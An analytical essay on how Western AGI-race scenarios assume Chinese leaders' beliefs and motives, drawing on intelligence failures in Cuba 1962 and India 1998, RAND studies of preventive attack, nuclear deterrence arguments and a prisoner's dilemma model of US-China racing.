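# How Western AGI scenarios model Chinese decisions, and the risk of mirror-imaging

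## What a scenario has to assume about Beijing

American think tanks, AI companies and forecasting groups publish scenarios about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A scenario is a structured story about a possible future, written to explore decisions and not always meant as a prediction. Most of these scenarios include Beijing as a character that learns of an American advance and responds by racing, stealing, sabotaging, attacking or bargaining. China's leaders have said little in public about what they would do, so the writer has to supply their beliefs and motives. The usual risk is mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in knowledge about another actor by assuming that it has the reasoning, values and fears the analyst would have in its place. Intelligence analysts have warned one another about this habit for decades. Writers can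 also make the opposite mistake and portray Beijing as stranger or more reckless than it is.

Take one question that such a scenario might pose. Reports appear that an American laboratory is a few months from automating AI research, so that its models would do most of the work of designing and training their successors. What does Beijing do? To answer, an author has to settle seven things:

- whether Chinese leaders believe the report
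- what they think is at stake
- how far behind they think China is
- how much risk they will accept
- which options they have
- who makes the decision
- whether they would trust an agreement with Washington

An author who never considers one of these questions still answers it implicitly, probably by assuming that Chinese leaders would decide as Americans would.

### Belief, stakes and risk

Beijing would start from the same public evidence as everyone else, plus whatever its spies could add, and Western specialists disagree about what that evidence shows. In Lambert's September podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI said he did not think OpenAI and Anthropic had published very strong evidence that the AI researcher's job would soon be fully automated. He was most struck by OpenAI's report that its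 researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month, but he thought even this might partly be an artifact of what OpenAI had counted. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that recent updates pointed to shorter timelines than people had previously thought. A Chinese analyst briefing the leadership that autumn could honestly have argued for either view.

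Leaders in Beijing would also ask why they were hearing the news at all. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), an assessment of the competition, points out that the two governments and the companies have little incentive to disclose progress or constraints. A report that automation is imminent could be true, but it could also be a pitch to investors or an argument for tighter export controls. A scenario in which Beijing acts within weeks therefore assumes that Chinese leaders made up their minds quickly, on evidence that people much closer to the laboratories found ambiguous.

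If they do believe it, their fears depend on what they take AGI to be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a common definition of AGI as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Many American scenarios add the idea of decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. AI could meet the definition without giving its holder that advantage. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and could sometimes fail to do so.

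People in Chinese laboratories seem to use a plainer notion of AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where laboratories defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. JPMorganChase sees a similar difference in government strategy, with Washington betting on the most capable models and Beijing on spreading good-enough ones through the economy. If China's leaders think this way, they would see the news from America as a matter of productivity and could bear coming second by some months, whereas leaders who thought in terms of decisive advantage would see it as a matter of the regime's survival. The views of engineers at a trade conference are weak evidence for what the Politburo believes, and whether Beijing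 is pursuing AGI at all is disputed. Still, an author who assumes that Beijing thinks in terms of decisive advantage needs some reason besides the view being common in San Francisco.

Appetite for risk is even harder to judge, because acting and waiting are both dangerous. An American writer who finds second place intolerable will easily assume that the Politburo would rather risk war than accept it. The fear of losing control of AI raises a similar problem. In some scenarios, Beijing moves against an American project because it fears that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might escape everyone's control. Graylin and colleagues found that contacts close to China's regulators used "safety" to mean security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying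 it more attention. As of mid-2026, a scenario in which China attacks out of fear of rogue AI assumes a fear that visitors had trouble finding, though an accident or a persuasive briefing could quickly create one.

### Options and agreements

The mildest response is for China to do more of what it already does: fund its own laboratories, build chips and data centres, and push AI into industry. A similar response is fast following, which means accepting second place at the frontier and quickly closing the gap by copying, stealing or rediscovering advances. There is good evidence that Chinese developers already do some of this. Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic chips, talent and data) and ones derived from the United States, such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Epoch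 AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

Fast following might work less well if a laboratory had automated its research. Distillation needs access to a model's outputs, and the laboratory could keep the system that does its research private. Beijing would then have to steal the model, rediscover the method or do without. An author who keeps China at its usual distance behind the leader should say which of these happens.

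China could go beyond copying to sabotage, which means damaging a rival's AI project without open military attack, for instance through cyber operations or insiders. It could also attack openly, and scenarios sometimes conflate two kinds of open attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, as when China strikes a data centre because automated research might make America unbeatable in three years. A preemptive attack answers a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, such as an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear forces next week. A preventive attacker must be confident about a long chain of technical and political forecasts, while a preemptive one needs only to be convinced of a single near event. The difference shrinks if the attacker believes that decisive advantage follows automation within weeks, which is one reason why assumptions about the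 speed of AI progress matter so much in scenarios that are supposedly about China.

Negotiation is the remaining option, and it depends on trust. Graylin and colleagues report that their Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several of them, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Conference guests have reasons to sound agreeable to American visitors, so their doubt may be more informative than their willingness to cooperate. A scenario in which Beijing refuses a deal can look plausible but give the wrong motive, because Beijing would act the same way whether it wanted to win or expected to be cheated. The motive matters for policy, since the first calls for deterrence and the second for better guarantees.

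### Who decides in China

The formal chain of command is short. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party as general secretary and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, including their nuclear weapons. The Politburo Standing Committee, seven men led by Xi, is the party's highest regular decision-making group. A military strike, or sabotage on a scale that risked war, would almost certainly need Xi's approval. An author has to make up which of the two bodies would discuss it, who would brief them on the technology, and whether anyone would argue back.

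Ministries and agencies hold most of the tools short of force. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs much of industrial policy, and the Cyberspace Administration sets the rules on what models may produce. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence, and the Foreign Ministry would conduct any talks. Local governments also matter in ordinary times. According to Graylin and colleagues, they supply AI firms with office space, some computing power and access to officials, and their superiors judge them on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. Winning a race to AGI is not among those criteria.

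Outsiders see the companies more clearly than any other part of the system. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. Graylin and colleagues saw the field narrowing sharply, with far fewer models on show than a year earlier, and they describe DeepSeek, the best-known developer, as now partly state-owned. A scenario in which a single Chinese national laboratory takes orders from Xi might come true under pressure, but it does not describe the industry in 2026.

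An episode that summer showed how little of the deliberation is visible to outsiders. Heads of Chinese laboratories told the visitors that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download and run a model. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had already met major technology firms about limiting foreign access. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the laboratories might not yet have been informed, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned restriction might be narrower than it sounded. Informed observers on the spot could not tell which explanation was right, even though this was a commercial question on which officials had consulted the industry. The Standing Committee publishes no minutes,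 and state media carry only brief summaries of some leadership meetings. Outsiders should expect to learn much less about a decision on whether to sabotage a foreign laboratory.

### The American lead in late 2026

A scenario needs to start from the actual gap between the US and China, though Chinese leaders may see that gap differently. Epoch AI measures the gap in models using a combined index of many benchmarks. With data through December 2025, it finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

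Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a front-end coding test in which it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated more cautiously that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In cyber operations, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier systems. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took hold. A fair range for the lag at the end of 2026 is three to nine months, depending on the task.

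All of this concerns released models. The report in the scenario is about work inside a laboratory, which these comparisons do not cover.

Chinese readers often see the AI gap with the US reported as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) described a 2.7% difference in Stanford's AI Index as near parity, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3%, the lowest on record. The same gap can look small as a percentage and large in months, even when both figures are accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 5% below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. But OpenAI's o3 had already beaten DeepSeek's score in April, almost eight months earlier. Outsiders don't know whether Xi is shown the gap as a percentage or in months.

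The gap in computing power is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can use more computing power than is located in China. Graylin and colleagues report that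 these developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Washington could try to close that route in a crisis.

In the scenario, the two gaps could lead Beijing to different decisions. If Chinese leaders looked at models, they would see that China was a few months behind, as it had repeatedly been before, and could decide to wait. If they looked at computing power, they might expect the gap to widen sharply once the Americans had automated research, because automation turns chips into research labour. A rival about to pull away is the classic motive for a preventive attack. Even then, Beijing would have reason to wait if it agreed with JPMorganChase, which judges that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse and counts energy supply as an expanding Chinese advantage.

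## The intelligence warning against mirror-imaging

The standard warning against mirror-imaging comes from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of papers he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer tells analysts to distrust reasoning that begins "if I were running the Indian Government", though he concedes that they may have no other way to start. Such reasoning assumes that Indian officials want what an American would want in their place. In 1977, many US analysts dismissed evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa because the country had no enemy against which it could usefully employ a bomb. Those who knew least about South Africa were especially inclined to dismiss the evidence. The South African government later admitted that it had built six nuclear bombs.

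### Why analysts fall back on their own reasoning

Heuer traces mirror-imaging to the way analysts normally work, which he calls situational logic. The analyst starts from the facts of the case, works out what the foreign government wants, and asks which available means would achieve it. Scenario writers do much the same. The method is sensible, but it requires the analyst to see the options as the foreign leaders do, including their misunderstandings. Outsiders usually know least about how those leaders see their options, and they fill the gap with their own values, often without noticing.

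Thin evidence makes mirror-imaging worse because less of it can contradict the analyst's guess. Analysts judging whether an army division is ready for combat follow agreed rules, so better data give a better answer. There are no agreed rules for judging what a government intends, and Heuer argues that the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's picture of that government as on the data. Analysts tend to interpret new reports to fit that picture. They also get little correction, because even when a forecast comes true, they rarely learn whether their reasons were right. Forecasting Beijing's reaction to AGI is an extreme case because no government has ever faced AGI.

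Analysts may hold on to their picture of an enemy even when good evidence contradicts it. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack, which compared analysts' general beliefs about the enemy with specific reports of preparations. In 1941, for example, Americans believed that Japan would avoid war because it knew the United States was stronger, much as they would doubt in 1950 that China would enter the Korean War. Whenever the beliefs and the reports conflicted, analysts went with their beliefs. All five cases were failures, though, so the study can't show how often such beliefs are right.

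### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62. The assessment, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies saw that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. But they reasoned that Soviet leaders "evidently" recognised that an offensive base might provoke the very intervention Moscow was trying to prevent. Missiles would also break with Soviet practice and imply a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had yet shown. The agencies thought a submarine base was more likely.

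Twenty-five days later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. According to Air Force Magazine (2012), the Soviet plan called for 24 medium-range and 16 intermediate-range missiles, and the longer-range ones could have reached all of the continental United States.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He described the evidence as poor. The agencies had no information that Moscow had decided to send missiles. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand reports in the six months before the discovery, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or perhaps three of these should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved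 the observers wrong.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, drew a different conclusion from much the same material. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his cables records that he was on honeymoon in France when he learned that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. He could not see why they would build such expensive defences unless they had something to hide. On 20 September he added that Moscow might take unexpected risks to gain a strong bargaining position. His analysts had already considered the idea and preferred other explanations. McCone was right, but he called part of his case a hunch, and this one success doesn't show that his method was better.

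In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) argues that the analysts were projecting when they assumed Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent's article gives no sign that anyone checked this assumption. Smith describes the Soviet leader in the analysts' minds as a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. The rest of the estimate holds up better. The drafters were right that Moscow feared an invasion of Cuba, and they based their belief in Soviet caution on how Moscow had behaved in earlier crises.

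In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok use Soviet documents, some declassified in 2022, to reconstruct Nikita Khrushchev's reasoning. He resented American assertiveness in Europe and feared that President Kennedy would invade Cuba and humiliate Moscow. He expected to keep the missiles secret until they were in place. Smith adds that Khrushchev thought working missiles would then stop the United States from acting. He therefore believed he could avoid the danger on which the American analysts had based their argument.

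The commander of the Soviet missile forces had visited Cuba and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles, and the secrecy of the deployment depended on this. Officers who later surveyed the sites found that the palms grew at least 40 feet apart and left about 94% of the ground exposed. They told their superiors, but Radchenko and Zubok report that the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

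### India, May 1998

India carried out three underground nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, according to its prime minister's statement to parliament, reprinted in Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998). The tests surprised the US intelligence agencies, although they had more evidence than in 1962. Best (1998) describes that evidence in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress. India had exploded a device in 1974. In late 1995 the agencies had spotted preparations for another test, and many observers credit American protests with stopping it. Then, in March 1998, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office leading a coalition. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons".

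Other evidence pointed the opposite way. Indian leaders told American officials that they were reviewing national security policy and were unlikely to act hastily. The planners shared the secret with only a few people and avoided preparations that satellites could easily detect.

The director of central intelligence asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah told reporters in June that both intelligence officials and policymakers had expected the BJP to behave as Americans would. They took its manifesto for the kind of campaign promise that Western politicians drop once in office. They also couldn't see why a government would give up economic benefits by testing. Heuer likewise says the faulty assumption was that fear of US sanctions would dissuade the new government, and he quotes Jeremiah's name for the problem, the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

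In Jeremiah's view, the BJP had simply meant what it said. Its previous government had lasted 13 days and its new coalition contained 14 parties, so it had good reason to hurry. On 9 June a senior Indian official, Jaswant Singh, gave India's own explanation, summarised in United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998). Singh listed five developments:

- the declared nuclear powers had legitimised nuclear weapons
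- the global nuclear order excluded India
- the balance of power in Asia was becoming unstable
- nuclear and missile proliferation in the region was going unchecked
- neighbouring countries had nuclear weapons

This was a public justification after the event, and it left out party politics. Still, all five points are about security and standing, whereas the Americans had been thinking about the economic cost.

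Projection explains only part of the failure. The events of 1995 gave analysts some reason to believe that American pressure worked, and the official assurances were also evidence, though misleading. Only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of this was an American failure and how much was India's success at keeping a secret, he answered "about equal". Projection did the most damage when analysts interpreted the manifesto, which anyone could read on the web. Knowing India well did not always prevent the mistake. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

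### The case for assuming ordinary rationality

Kent was irritated by critics who told him to think more like a Russian, since his office employed Soviet specialists to do that. He wrote that his office missed the missiles "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". A CIA veteran told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that colleagues had said, "We didn't think he was stupid enough to do it." The United States did react much as the analysts thought Moscow should expect, and Khrushchev backed down two weeks after the photographs.

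This defence has some merit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* reports that Anastas Mikoyan, an old friend of Khrushchev's who knew the United States well, also predicted an unpleasant reaction from Washington. If a senior Soviet politician shared the analysts' worry, their logic was not uniquely American. The CIA also could not have learned about the palm trees by studying Russian culture.

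But the analysts' job was to forecast what Khrushchev would do, wise or not, and for that they needed to know what he believed. Kent was still guessing about this in 1964. He suggested that Moscow might have seen American resolve soften after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith, citing later historical work, notes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was mainly worried about losing Cuba. The gamble was appallingly risky, but it partly succeeded by Khrushchev's own standards. Radchenko and Zubok recount that he withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

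Kent also makes the broader claim that predicting a foreign leader is usually not very difficult, and that formal estimates had got it right in "hundreds of cases". He says the method works when the leader is in his right mind, has to discuss the decision with advisers, understands his country's traditional interests, and is well informed. These conditions leave the leader few enough choices for an outsider to predict which one he will make. Kent offers no tally of correct and incorrect predictions, and he was defending his own office. He is probably at least partly right, though, because governments do predictable things most of the time. Correct forecasts do not lead to inquiries, so the famous cases make assuming ordinary rationality look less reliable than it is.

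Khrushchev failed the fourth condition because he was badly informed about his own operation. It is doubtful that Beijing meets this condition on AGI. Outsiders don't know what Xi Jinping's advisers tell him about AI, or whether a correction from a Chinese laboratory would reach Xi any faster than the news about the palm trees reached Khrushchev.

Kent also had a low opinion of the obvious alternative, the worst-case estimate, in which the analyst lists the worst things an adversary could do and warns that it may do them all. Readers will either ignore the warning or be frightened into a drastically wrong policy. A scenario writer who replaces an American-minded Beijing with a reckless one runs the same risk.

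### Making the other side too strange

Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, which included some former Communists. The players were soon giving Soviet problems "impeccable Marxist solutions" that, he says, would not have interested Stalin or Khrushchev. They no longer thought like Westerners, but they were reasoning from Marxist doctrine in a way that no real Soviet leader did.

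Heuer describes more serious examples. In 1948, many Americans thought of the Communist countries as a single bloc and so played down the split between Stalin and Yugoslavia's leader, Tito. In the late 1970s, specialists on Iran assumed that an authoritarian ruler will use force if his position is threatened, and that protesters cannot overthrow one who has the full support of effective security forces. For months after the evidence had turned, many of them still expected the Shah to survive. They had relied on what they thought they knew about authoritarian rulers in general, rather than imagining themselves in the Shah's place, and a writer on Beijing could easily do the same.

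One error can also lead to the other. Heuer observes that analysts who call a foreign government irrational have often projected American values onto it. A writer might expect Beijing to act like Washington and, when it doesn't, conclude that it is irrational.

The British strategist Ken Booth treated both errors as forms of ethnocentrism in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979). He used the word both for projecting one's own frame of reference onto others and for a sense of one's own group's superiority, which makes it easy to caricature other people. The American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested one such picture of China in *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of strategic culture, the lasting beliefs about force and security that supposedly shape how a state's leaders choose between options. Many writers had held that Chinese tradition favoured defence and diplomacy over force.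 Johnston read China's military classics alongside Ming dynasty officials' advice on dealing with the Mongols. He found that the officials mostly reasoned like hard-headed realists elsewhere, expecting conflict and preferring to attack when they were strong enough. Ming officials are weak evidence about today's Politburo, but Johnston's findings are a reason for caution about scenarios that credit Beijing with a special patience drawn from Sun Tzu.

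### A test for projection

An assumption is projection when it rests only on the author's own reasoning and would change if the author consulted evidence about the other side. It isn't projection just because an American would find it natural, since Chinese leaders may agree with Americans on many things. This test gives mixed results when applied to the two failures.

| Assumption | What it rested on | Projection? |
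| --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow knows how angry Americans are about Castro (1962) | Americans' knowledge of their own mood | Probably |
| Moscow avoids large risks (1962) | Soviet behaviour in earlier crises | No, though it was wrong |
| A party drops its radical promises once in office (1998) | Western politics | Yes |
| American pressure can stop an Indian test (1998) | Partly the events of 1995 | Only in part |

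The first row is uncertain because nobody knows what a check would have found, and Smith calls it debatable whether one would have changed the analysts' view of Khrushchev. The second row shows that an assumption can pass the test and still be false, because the test concerns where the assumption comes from. Kent's mock Kremlin also fails the test, because its players reasoned from doctrine when they could have looked at how Soviet leaders behaved.

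A scenario might have China attack an American data centre because its leaders cannot tolerate second place. The author should be able to support that assumption with Chinese evidence, such as a statement, a past decision or a known military doctrine. If the evidence points the other way and the author never looked for it, the assumption is projection. Often there is no good evidence either way. The author may then have to guess, and Heuer advises against putting much confidence in the result. He also suggests checking how far a conclusion depends on each assumption. Here, that means rewriting the scenario with leaders who can accept second place and seeing whether China still attacks.

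## RAND's studies of preventive attack in an AGI race

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has published a series of studies on whether a race to AGI could lead one country to attack another's AI programme. Some researchers reason from history and deterrence theory, while others build formal models. In the most developed model, China and the United States have identical preferences. The researchers often admit they are guessing about Beijing, so it is fairly easy to see where the guesses affect their results.

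### When an attack becomes more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, list the variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They ask how AGI would affect international politics if it arrived, without assessing whether it will. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions describe the probability of war as low in absolute terms.

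An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military advantage and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Leaders who doubt any of these have a reason to wait. If they think the lead will be temporary, for example, they can plan to catch up. A separate RAND report on whether the lead would last uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. All three expectations are common among American forecasters. That doesn't mean the Politburo shares them, and Chinese laboratories, which have a plainer notion of AGI, seem not to.

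In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the study that if belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, experts who explain to policymakers how powerful AI could become may be adding to the danger. He didn't think this settled the matter, since keeping governments uninformed also sounds reckless.

The study also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. By this reasoning, if an American laboratory wins the race, the United States is more likely to attack than China, though many scenarios have a lagging China attack the United States. Beijing would also have reason to fear an attack even if it planned none itself.

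Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, draws on past shifts of power between states and the spread of nuclear weapons in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He sorts the possible responses to a rival's progress and identifies what might lead a government to choose a preventive attack. The history includes cases of restraint, such as the American decision in the 1960s not to strike China's nuclear programme. Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A scenario writer could therefore have Beijing attack or wait, depending on how much risk the writer thinks it will accept.

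### Mueller on beliefs and deterrence

Mueller develops the argument in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He counts sabotage, cyber operations and assassination as preventive attacks, alongside missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. He classifies attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against states developing nuclear weapons.

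For deterrence, Mueller argues, the true pace of progress towards AGI and its true consequences matter less than what leaders believe about them. Beijing might attack because it feared an American weapon that could never work. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot resist
- defences that make a country invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack
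- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating an adversary's political system through information

An American author will probably start with the weapons. The Chinese Communist Party is so concerned with controlling information that it could be more alarmed by the last item, and respond with censorship and counter-espionage instead of missiles. This is also a guess, but it shows how an author can be right that Beijing is afraid and still predict the wrong response.

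Mueller also warns that China's leaders "might not have any interest" in preventive action. They might prefer to be fast followers, letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting China to put it to better use. Attacking would then be counterproductive, and spying on American research would be a priority. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mueller thus gives Beijing its own reasons for holding back, but presents them as possibilities and cites no Chinese source.

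His timetable makes an attack less urgent. Writing in 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Forecasts since then have predicted that AGI will arrive sooner. A Chinese leader who believed the newer forecasts would have less time to wait, although turning AGI into military power could still take years.

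Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack, and each requires different knowledge of Beijing. The first, denial, means making an attack look unlikely to succeed. The United States could defend its data centres, hide them, harden them or build spare capacity. It would pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker could still look for a weak point. Denial requires relatively little insight into Chinese motives, although Mueller notes that it fails if an attacker would lose so little by trying that even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. His definition of denial also includes striking the enemy's offensive capabilities first, which could start a major war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later took up the defensive side in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposing that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive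 a dangerous transition whatever course the race takes.

Deterrence by punishment works by threatening retaliation. American nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage a large open strike, but the United States might not retaliate against a limited or ambiguous attack, and a saboteur may expect never to be identified. Threatening China's own AI industry might not work either. A country that was losing the race might happily sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its opponent's more advanced one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Washington would have to identify and threaten something that Beijing valued more.

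Inducement means making peace more attractive than attack, for instance through transparency or an agreement to share technology. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, leans this way in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, preferring mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Inducement requires the most knowledge of China, because Washington must know what Beijing wants and whether Beijing believes American promises. The Chinese contacts whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

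### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in another chapter that the fear behind a preventive attack is probably mistaken. He does not expect AGI to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before the nuclear age, the stronger side could expect to win a war between major powers. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can hold out if it cares more about what is at stake.

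A country with AGI could escape this situation by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right in an operation that nobody could test, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chances. The target could also deploy decoys, choose its movements at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AGI made the oceans transparent, China could move missile submarines into Qinghai Lake, far from any navy that might hunt them. A perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI can brainwash a country's leaders, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in that case.

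If he is right, China could finish second in the AGI race and still be safe from conquest and able to resist coercion over anything it considered vital. No country could gain a decisive advantage, and a preventive attack would carry enormous risk for little gain. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which Beijing must either attack or submit.

Fearon's argument applies to well-protected nuclear forces, and Chinese leaders would have to believe it. He accepts that AGI could weaken a country's deterrent until the country adapted. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his own chapter that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a deliberate nuclear first strike unlikely even then. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other may be about to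 shoot, and he expects shorter timelines to increase the risk of panic. A Chinese attack would therefore be much more plausible in a scenario set during a crisis over Taiwan, when Chinese planners had begun to doubt their own missiles, than in one where the trigger is a peacetime report of an American breakthrough.

### Identical countries in a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the US and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B.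 If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse or war. Each has an even chance of finishing first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below one half.

One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
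| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. When c is larger, the game is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable because neither country would gain by accelerating alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because once the rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does and can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too.

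In an invented example where A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the expected gain from racing alone is 12. With c at 5, each country gets 70 if both hold back and 65 if both race. A country that races alone gets 77 and leaves its rival with 53. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 5 less than if both had held back. If c rises to 20, racing alone brings 62, which is less than the 70 from holding back together, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same.

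Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same A, B and c, and the same perceptions of them. Modellers have good reasons to do this. A model with few parameters is easy to solve, and it helps policymakers see which dangers come from the technology and which come from incentives that an agreement could change. Modellers also avoid having to invent a Chinese psychology or make Beijing the villain. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". It does treat the two countries alike, but some of its other assumptions are contested, such as that AGI will certainly arrive and that governments set the pace for companies.

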